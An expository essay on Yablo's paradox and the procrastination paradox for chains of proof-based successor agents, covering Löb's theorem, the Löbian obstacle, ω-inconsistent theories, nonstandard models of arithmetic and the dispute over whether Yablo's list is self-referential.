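# Yablo's paradox and the procrastination paradox for chains of successor agents

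## What are the two puzzles, and what logic is needed to state them?

Yablo's paradox is a puzzle about truth that the philosopher Stephen Yablo first described in 1985. In an infinite list of sentences, each sentence states that all the sentences after it are untrue, and there is no consistent way to sort them into true and untrue. The procrastination paradox is a puzzle about action that came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was then studying the mathematics of reliable artificial agents. In this puzzle, an agent wants a task done but does not care when. At every moment it seems to have a good reason to leave the task to its later self, so it never does the task.

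### The list and the button

Number the sentences of the list from 0 upwards:

- Y_0: for every k greater than 0, Y_k is not true.
- Y_1: for every k greater than 1, Y_k is not true.
- Y_2: for every k greater than 2, Y_k is not true.

The list continues without end, and for each n, Y_n is the sentence "for every k greater than n, Y_k is not true". No sentence on the list refers to itself or to any earlier one.

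Yablo's argument in *Paradox without Self-Reference* is short. Suppose that some Y_n is true. Then every later sentence is untrue, since that is what Y_n states, so Y_(n+1) is untrue. But the sentences after Y_(n+1) are also untrue, which is what Y_(n+1) states, so Y_(n+1) is true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence on the list is true. In particular, all the sentences after Y_0 are untrue. Since that is what Y_0 states, Y_0 is true, which contradicts the conclusion that no sentence is.

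The paradox depends on Yablo's list having no last sentence. If the list stopped at Y_2, nothing would come after Y_2, so "every later sentence is untrue" would hold trivially and Y_2 would be true. Y_0 and Y_1 would then be untrue, because each would have a true sentence after it. There would be no paradox. The same holds for a list of a million sentences, where the last is true and all the others are untrue.

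Fallenstein and Soares's version of the button puzzle, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, concerns an agent whose only goal is that a certain button be pressed at some time. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation one step later, running the same program. The agent reasons that if it does not press now, then at the next step it will either press or have found an argument that the button will be pressed even if it holds back then too. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it does nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares compare it to a person who is always planning to do some piece of work "later".

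We can treat the agent at each step as a separate agent, so agent 0's successor is agent 1, agent 1's is agent 2, and so on. This also covers an agent that rewrites its own program or builds a new machine to carry on its work. Let A_n be the statement "agent n presses the button" and E_n be "some agent after agent n presses the button". Each agent n does not press the button because it has convinced itself of E_n, so no agent ever presses it and every E_n is false.

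The argument is weakest in the case where the successor also holds back. There the agent infers "a press is coming" from "my successor will have an argument that a press is coming", which assumes that its successor's arguments are sound. This assumption seems hard to object to, since the successor reasons exactly as the agent does and the agent presumably trusts its own reasoning. To see what problems the assumption causes, one has to state it in formal logic.

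### Truth, proof and sentences about themselves

The T-schema is the principle that Tr(φ), meaning "the sentence φ is true", holds if and only if φ. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This seemingly obvious principle leads to a contradiction when applied to a liar sentence, a sentence L that reads "L is not true", because it implies that L is true if and only if L is not true. Yablo's argument also uses the T-schema each time it moves from "Y_n is true" to what Y_n states, or back.

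The logician Saul Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, thought it hopeless to object that L is not a proper sentence. Anyone can give the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short", and the language then contains a sentence about itself. Wording alone also doesn't show which sentences are paradoxical. In Kripke's example, Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, which is an ordinary remark. But suppose that Jones says nothing else about Watergate, and that Nixon's assertions about it are evenly split between true and false, apart from one more, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true". Then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false.

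A construction inside arithmetic, due to Kurt Gödel, avoids names like "Jack" for anyone who still distrusts them. It is usually carried out in Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory whose axioms describe zero, the step from a number to the next, addition and multiplication. PA also includes the principle of induction, by which a property belongs to every number if it belongs to 0 and passes from each number to the next. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and, using induction, that every number is even or odd.

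Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number. Whether a given number codes a proof of φ can then be settled by calculation, and PA proves the results of such calculations. "PA proves φ" can therefore be written as the arithmetical statement that some number codes a PA proof of φ. The formula that expresses this is called a provability predicate. The agents prove things in theories T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, all of them extensions of PA, and Provable_n(φ) is the arithmetical statement that T_n proves φ. For example, PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, and some number codes that proof. PA proves that the number does so, and hence also proves that PA proves 2 + 2 = 4.

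The diagonal lemma produces sentences that refer to themselves. For any property F that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if the code number of D has F". To construct D, let d be the operation that takes the code number of a formula with one blank, fills the blank with that number, and returns the code number of the resulting sentence. Let B be the formula "d of ___ has F", and let D be the result of filling B's blank with B's own code number. D then states that d of B's code number has F, and d of B's code number is the code number of D.

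If F is "is not provable in PA", the lemma gives Gödel's own sentence, which holds if and only if PA does not prove it. If the language has a truth predicate and F is "is not true", the lemma gives the liar. A version of the lemma for formulas with a blank for a number gives Yablo's whole list at once, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* explains. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the list involves self-reference after all.

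### Consistent theories that prove falsehoods

A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if all its arithmetical theorems are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness is the stronger condition, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a clear example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. The theorem is that no consistent theory that extends PA, and whose axioms a computer could list, proves its own consistency. If PA is consistent, as almost everyone believes, then it does not prove "PA is consistent", so adding the opposite statement to PA as a new axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory, U, is consistent but not sound, because its new axiom, "some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1", is false.

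U proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, but for each particular number, such as 17, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof. A theory that proves that some number has a property, and also proves of each particular number that it lacks that property, is ω-inconsistent. U is still consistent in the ordinary sense, because a proof has finitely many lines and cannot use all of the infinitely many results about particular numbers.

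Like every consistent theory of this kind, U has a model, which is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary numbers are the standard model of PA, but PA also has models that contain all the ordinary numbers plus elements larger than every one of them. ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* gives the usual argument, which adds to PA the infinitely many statements "x is not 0", "x is not 1", "x is not 2" and so on. Any finite set of these statements holds in the standard model if x is a large enough number. By the compactness theorem, a collection of statements has a model if every finite part of it does, so the whole collection has a model. In that model, x is a number that can't be reached by counting up from 0. The models of U are all nonstandard, and the "number" that codes a proof of 0 = 1 is one of the unreachable elements.

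This is a serious problem for an agent waiting for someone to press a button, because a theory like U might prove E_0, "some agent after agent 0 presses the button", even though the press exists only in the theory's nonstandard models, at a step after every finite step. Similarly, Ketland notes in *Yablo's Paradox* that adding the Yablo sentences to arithmetic, with a separate instance of the T-schema for each, gives a theory that is consistent but ω-inconsistent.

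Whether a consistent extension of PA can prove a false statement depends partly on the statement's form. A Σ1 statement has the form "some number passes this mechanical check", and a Π1 statement has the form "every number passes this mechanical check". "PA is inconsistent" is Σ1, since it means that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, and "PA is consistent" is Π1. PA proves every true Σ1 statement, because it can verify that a particular number passes the check. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) uses this fact to show that a consistent extension of PA can't prove a false Π1 statement. Such a statement has a counterexample that PA can verify, so any extension that also proved the statement would be inconsistent. A consistent extension can still prove false Σ1 statements, as U's new axiom shows.

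The two forms correspond to two kinds of goal. Fallenstein's example of a Π1 goal is "do not destroy the world", assuming a finite computation can determine whether the world still exists at any given time. The button goal E_n is Σ1 if we can find out whether agent k presses the button by running its program, so it is the kind of goal a consistent theory can be wrong about.

### Why the agents need trust

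The agents in this literature act only on proofs. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, a clever component that the designers do not fully trust suggests an action, along with a formal proof in some theory T that the action does at least as well as a safe default, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default. An outside observer can see that such an agent never does worse than the default in expectation, because it either takes the default or takes an action that T has proved to be at least as good, and what T proves is true.

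If the suggested action is to build a successor with the same design, the agent has to prove that the successor will do well. If it could work out in advance what the successor would do in every situation, it would hardly need the successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates a requirement from earlier work, the Vingean principle, that a theory of such agents has to allow that the builder cannot predict what the successor will choose. The builder therefore has to argue from the successor's general properties. The obvious way is to repeat the onlooker's argument inside the builder's own theory: the successor either takes the default or acts on a proof, and what it proves is true.

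That last clause expresses the trust. For a chain of agents, we express this trust with the trust schema (also called the soundness or reflection schema), which consists of all statements of the form "if T_(n+1) proves φ, then φ". Agent n needs these statements as theorems of T_n so that it can infer φ from the fact that its successor has proved φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out having all the agents use the same consistent theory T. When φ is "0 = 1", the schema contains "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". This amounts to saying that T is consistent, and if T proves its own consistency, T is inconsistent.

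Löb's theorem is sharper because it applies to individual sentences. It says that if a theory T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. A short argument derives this from Gödel's theorem. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" but does not prove φ. Then adding "not φ" to T gives a consistent theory. This enlarged theory proves "not φ", so it also proves that T does not prove φ. It can also prove that if T does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" to T leads to no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this sort can do. So T must prove φ.

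Suppose an agent's theory proves "if I can prove that someone will press the button, then someone will". By Löb's theorem, the theory also proves that someone will press it, whatever the facts about buttons and agents. Fallenstein and Soares describe a parallel result in their model, in which the theory would prove that every available action is at least as good as the successor's default, so the default would be the worst policy.

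An agent that uses an ordinary theory without the schema, such as ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory), avoids this problem but cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory, even when the change to its program is plainly harmless. This is the Löbian obstacle, a name Fallenstein and Soares take from a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on agents that build successors. Fallenstein and Soares also point out that the obstacle helps in the button problem, where an agent that cannot trust its successor has no proof that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a later MIRI workshop, compares the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox to Scylla and Charybdis.

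An easy way past the obstacle is to start with ZFC and let each higher theory be the one below it plus the trust schema for the one below. An agent that starts seven levels up can build a successor six levels up, and so on, but after seven rewrites the agent is left with ZFC, which has no trust schema for a further successor. To let the chain continue forever, one can number the theories the other way, so that T_0 proves the trust schema for T_1, T_1 proves it for T_2, and so on without end. No theory in this chain has to prove its own soundness, but the button puzzle returns as a theorem that every theory in the chain has only nonstandard models.

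### Where the puzzles came from

Both histories include a chain of this shape. When Kripke was writing, the orthodox treatment of the liar was Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages. The bottom language L_0 has no truth predicate, L_1 has one for L_0, L_2 has one for L_1, and so on. No language has its own truth predicate, so nobody can write down the liar. The question of whether a sentence is true can be traced down the levels to sentences that do not mention truth. Kripke called sentences that can be traced down in this way grounded. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he remarked that standard theorems also permit a descending chain, in which each language L_i has a truth predicate for L_(i+1) and there is no bottom. He said he did not know whether such a chain could give rise to ungrounded sentences, or even quite how to state the problem.

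Albert Visser showed in 1989 that paradox can arise in a descending chain of this kind. Yablo had found his own version, with one language and one truth predicate, and included it in a 1985 article, "Truth and Reflection". He knew of neither Kripke's remark nor Visser's work, and at first he made little of the example because the leading formal theories of truth seemed able to handle it. Kripke's prodding helped change his mind. Discussion grew after he published a two-page note in the journal *Analysis* (Yablo 1993), and Ketland's bibliography lists about three dozen items up to 2011. Çevik suggests that "Visser-Yablo paradox" would perhaps be a fairer name.

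Yablo came to see from the example, and spelled out in 2006, that Tarski's remedy has two parts. The first is to keep each language's truth predicate out of that language, which stops the liar but not the list. Stopping the list also requires the second part, which is that the hierarchy of languages must not descend forever.

The procrastination paradox has a different origin, in research on self-improving agents. In *New report* (2015), MIRI explained that its researchers expected artificial agents to one day improve themselves well beyond human intelligence, and wanted the first agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contained an endless chain of theories, each of which proves the soundness of the next. The chain was consistent but, as Fallenstein reports, unsound. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) lists seven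 short notes from a workshop on logic, probability and reflection held from 14 to 20 December 2013. In one of them, *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) set out a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showing that the unsoundness was not specific to that construction. Another was Fallenstein's note on sound chains. Research has since expanded beyond logical agents. Demski and colleagues turn to agents that weigh probabilities, because Löb's theorem had been such a serious obstacle for agents that need proofs.

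The two chains look very much alike. In Kripke's, each language has a truth predicate for the next one, and in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, each theory proves the soundness of the next one. Neither chain has a last member, nothing in either needs to refer back to itself, and nonstandard numbers appear in the study of both puzzles. But a Yablo sentence denies the truth of every sentence after it, whereas an agent relies on what comes after it. The puzzles also use different concepts, since the agents use proof, which arithmetic can define, and the sentences use truth, which it cannot. It remains to be seen whether one puzzle can be turned into the other or whether they only share a structure.

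## Does the Yablo list yield a contradiction, and does it avoid self-reference?

The Yablo list stays consistent even with a separate instance of the T-schema for every sentence on it, whereas a single instance makes the liar contradictory. Logicians discovered this by formalizing the list in arithmetic, and the formula they used led to a dispute over whether the list refers to itself.

### The whole list in one formula

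A single formula with a blank, Y(x), can generate all the sentences on the list. Filling the blank with 0 gives Y_0, filling it with 1 gives Y_1, and so on. A formula with an open blank is neither true nor false, but a number satisfies it if filling the blank with that number gives a true sentence. For example, 4 satisfies "x is even" because "4 is even" is true. Likewise, "k satisfies Y(x)" amounts to "Y_k is true". Arithmetic cannot define this relation, called satisfaction, so we add a new symbol for it to the language of PA.

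The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy constructs Y(x) with a two-place version of the diagonal lemma. Take any relation R between the code number of a formula and a number. There is a formula D(x) for which PA proves that, for every x, D(x) holds if and only if R holds between the code number of D(x) and x. The construction is the one that gave the liar, except that the formula has a second blank, which stays open. For the list, let R be the relation that holds between a formula and x if no number greater than x satisfies the formula. The lemma then gives a formula Y(x) and a theorem of PA, the uniform Yablo principle:

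- For every n, Y(n) holds if and only if no k greater than n satisfies Y(x).

This principle is harmless by itself. If no number satisfied Y(x), for instance, Y(n) would simply hold for every n. A contradiction requires a further assumption that connects satisfying Y(x) with what Y(x) states. The generalised satisfaction principle does this for the whole list at once:

- For every n, n satisfies Y(x) if and only if Y(n) holds.

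### The contradiction, line by line

Together the two principles are inconsistent:

1. For every n, n satisfies Y(x) if and only if no k greater than n satisfies Y(x). (This combines the two principles.)
2. Suppose that some number a satisfies Y(x).
3. By line 1, no number greater than a satisfies Y(x).
4. In particular, a + 1 does not satisfy Y(x).
5. Every number greater than a + 1 is also greater than a, so by line 3 none of these numbers satisfies Y(x).
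6. By line 1, it follows that a + 1 satisfies Y(x).
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so a does not satisfy Y(x). Since a could have been any number, no number satisfies Y(x).
8. In particular, no number greater than 0 satisfies Y(x), so by line 1, 0 does.
9. Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other.

Ketland (2005), in *Yablo's Paradox and ω-Inconsistency*, points out that after line 1 the argument has nothing to do with truth. If we replaced "satisfies Y(x)" with "is red" throughout, it would show that nobody can colour the numbers so that a number is red if and only if no greater number is red. The argument uses only the facts that every number has a greater one and that "greater than" is transitive. Ketland compares deriving a contradiction from line 1 to deriving one from "L is true if and only if L is not true", which is trivial. The interesting question is which assumptions about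 truth lead to line 1.

### Why the separate instances are not enough

Yablo's list as he wrote it consists of particular sentences, and we can make one assumption about each: "0 satisfies Y(x) if and only if Y(0) holds", "1 satisfies Y(x) if and only if Y(1) holds", and so on. Ketland proved that PA remains consistent when we add all of these assumptions, even together with the T-schema for every sentence of ordinary arithmetic, so they are not enough to derive a contradiction.

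A compactness argument shows why. The assumptions for the numbers up to 100, for example, all hold in the standard model if we let 101 be the only number that satisfies Y(x). Y(0) to Y(100) are then false, as the assumptions require, because a greater number, 101, satisfies Y(x). The same method works for any other finite set of assumptions. So every finite part of the theory has a model, and by the compactness theorem the whole theory has one too.

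That model can't be the standard one. Lines 2 to 7 of the derivation still work for any particular number, because they need assumptions about satisfaction only for that number and the next. The theory therefore proves of each particular number that it does not satisfy Y(x). It also proves that some number satisfies Y(x), since otherwise 0 would. This makes the theory ω-inconsistent, and in each of its models any number that satisfies Y(x) is one of the unreachable elements.

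Ketland also describes such a model directly. It is a nonstandard model of PA in which one unreachable element, b, is the only thing that satisfies Y(x). Each ordinary number n is less than b, so Y(n) is false, and n does not satisfy Y(x), as the assumption for n requires. The generalised satisfaction principle fails in this model, but only for unreachable elements. For example, nothing greater than b + 1 satisfies Y(x), so Y(b + 1) holds, but b + 1 does not satisfy Y(x).

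We can add such a b to any nonstandard model of PA without changing its arithmetic, and Ketland concludes that the theory proves no arithmetical statement that PA doesn't already prove. Ketland's theory is therefore arithmetically sound if PA is, unlike U, which extends PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Its only errors concern the truth of the Yablo sentences.

One can also keep the generalised satisfaction principle and replace the uniform Yablo principle with its infinitely many instances. The encyclopedia reports that this combination is consistent too, and we can again use b to get a model, by letting both Y(x) and satisfaction hold only of b. But this replacement only works if Y(x) is a new symbol and we assume nothing else about it. If Y(x) comes from the diagonal lemma, PA proves the uniform Yablo principle, so only the satisfaction principle can be weakened.

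### From each to all

The informal argument fails in first-order arithmetic when it concludes that no sentence on the list is true. Given only a separate assumption for each sentence, the theory proves that Y_0 is not true, that Y_1 is not true, and so on, each by a short proof of its own. It cannot prove "for every n, Y_n is not true", because a finite proof cannot use infinitely many theorems.

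The ω-rule permits this step. It lets us infer that F holds of every number from infinitely many premises, F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, one for each ordinary number. With this rule, the contradiction returns immediately. But the rule is so strong that, as the encyclopedia notes, adding it to first-order arithmetic gives a complete system, one that settles every arithmetical question. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computer could list the theorems of such a system.

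Ketland concludes that the list is not strictly paradoxical and suggests calling it "ω-paradoxical", because no assignment of truth values works on the ordinary numbers. According to the encyclopedia, the paradox needs either the two uniform principles or reasoning that goes beyond first-order arithmetic. The uniform principles seem a modest assumption. Someone who accepts the T-schema for Y_0, Y_1 and all the others presumably does so because of a general view about truth, not after checking infinitely many sentences. Yablo's own argument begins with an arbitrary Y_n, so it already has the uniform form. Ketland's theorem shows that this argument relies on a general principle about truth that the list does not contain, but the theorem doesn't refute the argument.

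### Arithmetic without nonstandard numbers

Nonstandard elements are not numbers in the ordinary sense, and second-order arithmetic excludes them. In PA, induction covers only properties that a formula can express, but in second-order arithmetic it covers every set of numbers, including the set of numbers reachable by counting up from 0. This set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains every number. Richard Dedekind proved that every model of second-order arithmetic is a copy of the natural numbers.

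Picollo's *Yablo's paradox in second-order languages* (2013) distinguishes two senses in which sentences can be paradoxical. In the first, we can derive a contradiction from them with principles we already accept. In the second, no consistent assignment of truth values to them is possible. In first-order arithmetic, the list with its separate assumptions is paradoxical in neither sense. Picollo shows that in second-order arithmetic we still can't derive a contradiction, but the list has no model, so it is paradoxical only in the second sense. The list can lack a model without yielding a contradiction because second-order proofs are still finite. Each proof uses only finitely many assumptions about the list, and these have a model of the kind we built with 101.

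Barrio and Picollo (2013), in *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth in Second-Order Languages*, argue that an ω-inconsistent theory of truth over second-order arithmetic is useless as an account of truth about numbers, because no interpretation makes all its theorems true. One of their examples is the Friedman–Sheard theory, in which a sentence is provable if and only if it is provable that the sentence is true. A theorem by Vann McGee implies that this theory is ω-inconsistent. Barrio and Picollo show that, over second-order arithmetic, it is consistent and proves only true arithmetical statements, but has no model. Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, give five further arguments against ω-inconsistent theories, in reply to Yatabe's defence of first-order ones.

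The objection is strongest for people who think that second-order arithmetic captures what we mean by "number". In the first-order case, a defender can at least point to a model. But the result is still odd, because the theory proves that some sentence on the list is true and also proves, of each sentence on the list that anyone could write down, that it is not true.

By Ketland's result, an ω-consistent extension of PA cannot include the T-schema for every Yablo sentence. *Visibilism and Visibility Theory* (Bjørdal, 2026) presents a theory that keeps ω-consistency by restricting how a truth-like predicate, called visibility, interacts with "for every". The theory evaluates sentences in stages, and a sentence is visible at a stage if it has held at every stage from some earlier one up to that point. Suppose F(0) holds from stage 1 onwards, F(1) from stage 2 onwards, and so on. At the first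 stage after all the finite ones, each of these sentences is visible. But "for every x, F(x)" is not visible, because it has not held at any finite stage from 1 onwards.

McGee's argument requires exchanging the order of "for every" and the truth predicate, to go from "for every x, F(x) is true" to "it is true that F(x) for every x". In Bjørdal's theory the corresponding exchange for visibility is an axiom, but the axiom is not itself visible, which is enough to block the argument. Bjørdal says that ω-consistency requires giving up the visible form of the axiom. The exchange is again a step from each to all, though here it takes place inside the truth-like predicate.

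### The argument without numbers

The contradiction uses only two facts about order, so it doesn't require numbers. Salehi (2019), in *Sometime a Paradox, Now Proof*, replaces "greater than" with an arbitrary relation, pictured as arrows between points. In graph theory, a kernel is a set that contains exactly those points whose arrows all lead outside the set. If each point is a sentence stating that all the sentences its arrows lead to are untrue, then a kernel is a consistent choice of which sentences are true. Yablo's argument becomes the theorem that a graph has no kernel if every point has an outgoing arrow and, whenever arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, an arrow also leads from x to z. Salehi shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each point x has an arrow to some point y and to every point that y's arrows lead to.

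Some such condition is necessary. If each sentence in an infinite list stated only that the next one is untrue, the even-numbered points would form a kernel, so we could take the even-numbered sentences to be true and the odd-numbered ones untrue. Yablo's list is paradoxical only because each of its sentences is about all the later ones.

Salehi also proves that no first-order sentence about arrows, and no infinite collection of such sentences, holds in exactly the graphs that have no kernel. For single sentences, the proof looks at graphs in which each point has exactly one outgoing arrow and at most one incoming arrow. Points along the arrows must alternate between being in the kernel and outside it, so a kernel exists if and only if there is no cycle of odd length. Excluding odd cycles takes infinitely many first-order sentences, one for each odd length. By compactness, any single sentence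 that holds in all of these graphs without odd cycles also holds in some graph consisting of one very long odd cycle. So although first-order logic can prove the result about kernels under suitable conditions, it can't express in general what Yablo's argument shows to be impossible.

*Theoremizing Yablo's Paradox* (Karimi and Salehi, 2014) turns the argument into a theorem of linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. Formulas in this logic describe what holds now, at the next step, and at every step from now on. According to the theorem, no statement can be true, at every step, exactly when it is false at all later steps. For example, a person might say every day, "From tomorrow on, what I say will always be false", and say nothing else. By definition, the steps of time in this logic are ordered like the natural numbers, so there is no unreachable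 day on which the person could be right, and the inference from each day to all days is valid.

Karimi and Salehi treat three other versions of the list in the same way. In one, the pattern of Roy Sorensen's queue of students, each sentence states that some later sentence is untrue. In another, each sentence states that all sentences from some later point on are untrue, and in the third, each states that infinitely many later sentences are untrue.

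### Priest's charge of circularity

Yablo offered his list as a paradox without self-reference, but the same formula Y(x) is the main evidence that the list is self-referential. Graham Priest argued this in a 1997 paper, which *w-Circularity of Yablo's Paradox* (Çevik, 2020) quotes at length. When Yablo's argument passes from "Y_n is true" to "every later sentence is untrue", n stands for an arbitrary number, because the argument goes on to generalise over it. The T-schema can't justify this step, since it applies only to complete sentences. As Priest notes, it makes no sense to say that "x is white" is true if and only if x is white. The argument therefore needs the notion of a number satisfying a formula with a free variable, and the formula it needs refers to itself: "no number greater than x satisfies this formula".

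Here a fixed point is a sentence or formula that PA proves equivalent to a statement about its own code number. The liar is a fixed point of "is not true". Similarly, Y(x) is a fixed point of the relation we used to construct it, as the uniform Yablo principle states. Priest concluded that the circularity was "manifest".

Hannes Leitgeb and Roy Cook independently replied that fixed points are too common to explain anything. Every formula of arithmetic with one blank is a fixed point of some relation. For example, let c be the code number of "x is even". Then x is even if and only if x is even and c is a number, so "x is even" is a fixed point of the relation "x is even and c is a number". This example may seem trivial because the condition on c is always true, but the encyclopedia gives a construction that starts from any relation R. For any formula F(x), the diagonal lemma provides a formula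 G(x) that holds if and only if F(x) and "R holds between F and G" have the same truth value. It follows that F(x) holds if and only if G(x) and "R holds between F and G" have the same truth value, so F(x) is a fixed point of a relation built from R and G.

Priest is therefore right that Y(x) is a fixed point, but "x is even" is also a fixed point, and it produces no paradox. Circularity must mean something narrower than being a fixed point if it is to explain the paradox. Picollo, in *The Old-Fashioned Yablo Paradox*, also finds the notion of circularity in this debate defective. She proposes a partial replacement and argues that, by its standard, one can formulate the list without circularity in an extension of first-order arithmetic.

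### Infinitely long sentences and finite reasoners

In *There Are Non-circular Paradoxes (But Yablo's Isn't One of Them!)* (2006), Cook accepts that the arithmetical version of the list is circular in Priest's sense. His non-circular paradox uses infinitely long sentences. Y_0 is "Y_1 is false, and Y_2 is false, and Y_3 is false, and so on", written out in full, and Y_1 is the same sentence without its first clause. This version uses no formula with a blank and no diagonal lemma, and Cook later proved that it contains no fixed points of any kind. Compactness also fails for languages with infinitely long sentences, so the whole list can be contradictory even though any finite number of its sentences are consistent together. This version has no nonstandard numbers at which a sentence could be true.

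Priest had anticipated this kind of move. He imagined an opponent who proves each "Y_n is not true" separately and then applies the ω-rule, so that the argument never mentions satisfaction. He replied that no finite reasoner ever applies the ω-rule. We know that all the infinitely many proofs exist only because we have one method that produces them, and the conclusion rests on this finite knowledge. Priest gets some support from Ketland, who notes that if we write the list in an infinitary language, the uniform principle in line 1 reappears in our own reasoning about that language.

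This tells us something about how people come to know that the list is paradoxical. Whether it tells us anything about the list itself is what Sorensen and Jc Beall disagreed about. Sorensen conceded that any description of the list by a finite thinker is self-referential, but denied that this makes the list self-referential. Beall (2001), in *Is Yablo's paradox non-circular?*, reports three of his arguments:

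- God could write out the list in two minutes by taking one minute over the first sentence, half a minute over the second, and so on.
- We can specify a sequence by pointing at it, as with an infinite queue of students, and then we need no description.
- A self-referential description can pick out something that isn't self-referential. "Any sentence that has fewer words than this very sentence" picks out "The cat is on the mat", among others.

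Beall replied that all of this is true but irrelevant. He argued that we fix what a name refers to either by pointing at the thing or by describing it. Nobody has ever seen Yablo's infinite list, so "Yablo's paradox" must refer to whatever fits our description of it. According to Beall, Priest has shown that only a circular list fits that description, so Yablo's list is circular.

The weak point in this reply is the claim that only a circular list could fit the description. Beall takes this claim from Priest, whose evidence is the fixed point in Y(x). But if every formula is a fixed point of something, this evidence does not distinguish the list from harmless sequences of sentences. Cook's version has no fixed points, yet it also seems to fit Yablo's description, since each of its sentences denies the truth of all the later ones. Someone who rejects infinitely long sentences can still reject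 this version. That objection is serious, and the encyclopedia leaves it open, but it concerns which sentences exist and has little to do with self-reference.

Çevik observes that Priest's construction defines satisfaction by reference to a totality that already includes it, and proposes a compromise. He calls a collection of sentences ω-circular if all its sentences together imply that one of them is false. Every finite part of the Yablo list is consistent, so the list is circular only "in the limit". This accurately describes when the contradiction appears, but it doesn't seem to describe circularity. The statements "n is an ordinary number", "n is not 0", "n is not 1" and so on would also count as ω-circular, because any finite number of them can be true together but all of them can't, yet none of them refers to any other.

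### Which sentences depend on which

A more promising approach defines self-reference by what each sentence's truth depends on. Hsiung's *What Paradoxes Depend on* uses Leitgeb's 2005 definition, under which a sentence depends on a set of sentences if knowing which of them count as true is enough to work out whether the sentence holds. The liar depends on the set that contains only the liar, and "2 + 2 = 4" depends on the empty set. "This sentence is either true or untrue" also depends on the empty set, because it holds whatever we count as true, so it isn't self-referential by this definition even though it mentions itself.

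For each sentence in a collection, we choose a set of sentences that it depends on and draw an arrow from it to each member of that set. Hsiung calls the collection self-referential if, whichever sets we choose, some path of arrows leads from a sentence back to itself. The liar has an arrow to itself, and two sentences that are about each other form a loop of two arrows. In the Yablo list, each sentence Y_n depends on the set of all later sentences. If we choose these sets, every arrow leads to a later sentence, so no path returns to its start and the list is not self-referential by this definition.

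Hsiung's main theorem is that a paradoxical collection of sentences without self-reference must contain a sentence that depends on infinitely many others. To prove this, suppose we can draw arrows from each sentence to the ones it depends on so that each sentence has only finitely many arrows and no path returns to its start. Any finite part of the collection then has some sentences with no arrows to the rest of that part. We can evaluate those first, then the sentences that depend only on them, and so on, which gives the whole part a workable assignment of true and untrue.

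To extend this to an infinite collection, we list the sentences and consider every finite string of "true" and "untrue" that begins a workable assignment to some longer initial part of the list. These strings form a tree with at most two branches at each fork, and the tree contains strings of every length. By König's infinity lemma, the tree has an endless path, which gives a value to every sentence. These values are consistent because each sentence depends on finitely many others. A long enough stretch of the path includes all of them and is part of a workable assignment.

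Only the last step of this proof fails for the Yablo list. In a finite list, only the last sentence is true. The endless path has no last sentence, so it makes every sentence untrue. But if every sentence after Y_0 is untrue, Y_0 should be true. We can't find this mistake by checking any finite part of the path, because Y_0 depends on all the sentences after it.

By this definition, Yablo was right that his list avoids self-reference. The definition is only one way to make "self-reference" precise, and Hsiung says the paper was not meant to settle the dispute over Yablo's list. But the definition fits the undisputed cases, and unlike Priest's criterion, it doesn't count every formula as circular.

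Hsiung also discusses a different kind of circularity, which the list shares with the liar. Suppose we evaluate sentences at several points with arrows between them, and require only that when an arrow leads from point u to point v, Tr(φ) holds at v if and only if φ holds at u. The ordinary T-schema is the case of a single point with an arrow to itself. With two points and an arrow in each direction, the liar produces no contradiction, because it can hold at one point and fail at the other. It produces one only if the points and arrows include a cycle with an odd number of steps. Hsiung reports that the same is true of the Yablo list, so its contradiction depends on a cycle among the evaluation points, even though no sentence on the list leads back to itself.

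## What values do the Yablo sentences get in fixed-point theories of truth?

If the Yablo sentences are numbered by the ordinary natural numbers, they cannot all be either true or false. In Kripke's theory of truth a sentence can be neither, and the theory leaves every sentence on the list without a value. Kripke regards a sentence as an attempt to make a statement, and the attempt can fail if the facts are unfavourable. "Undefined" therefore means that the sentence has no truth value, not that it has a third value or a degree of truth between true and false.

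### How the construction works

Kripke imagines teaching the word "true" to someone who doesn't know it, using the rule that we may call a sentence true exactly when we may assert it, and deny that it is true exactly when we may deny it. A learner who can already assert "Snow is white" can now assert "'Snow is white' is true". If a newspaper printed "Snow is white" one day, the learner can also assert "Some sentence in that day's paper is true", and can then call this new sentence true as well. The learner settles more and more sentences this way, though perhaps not all.

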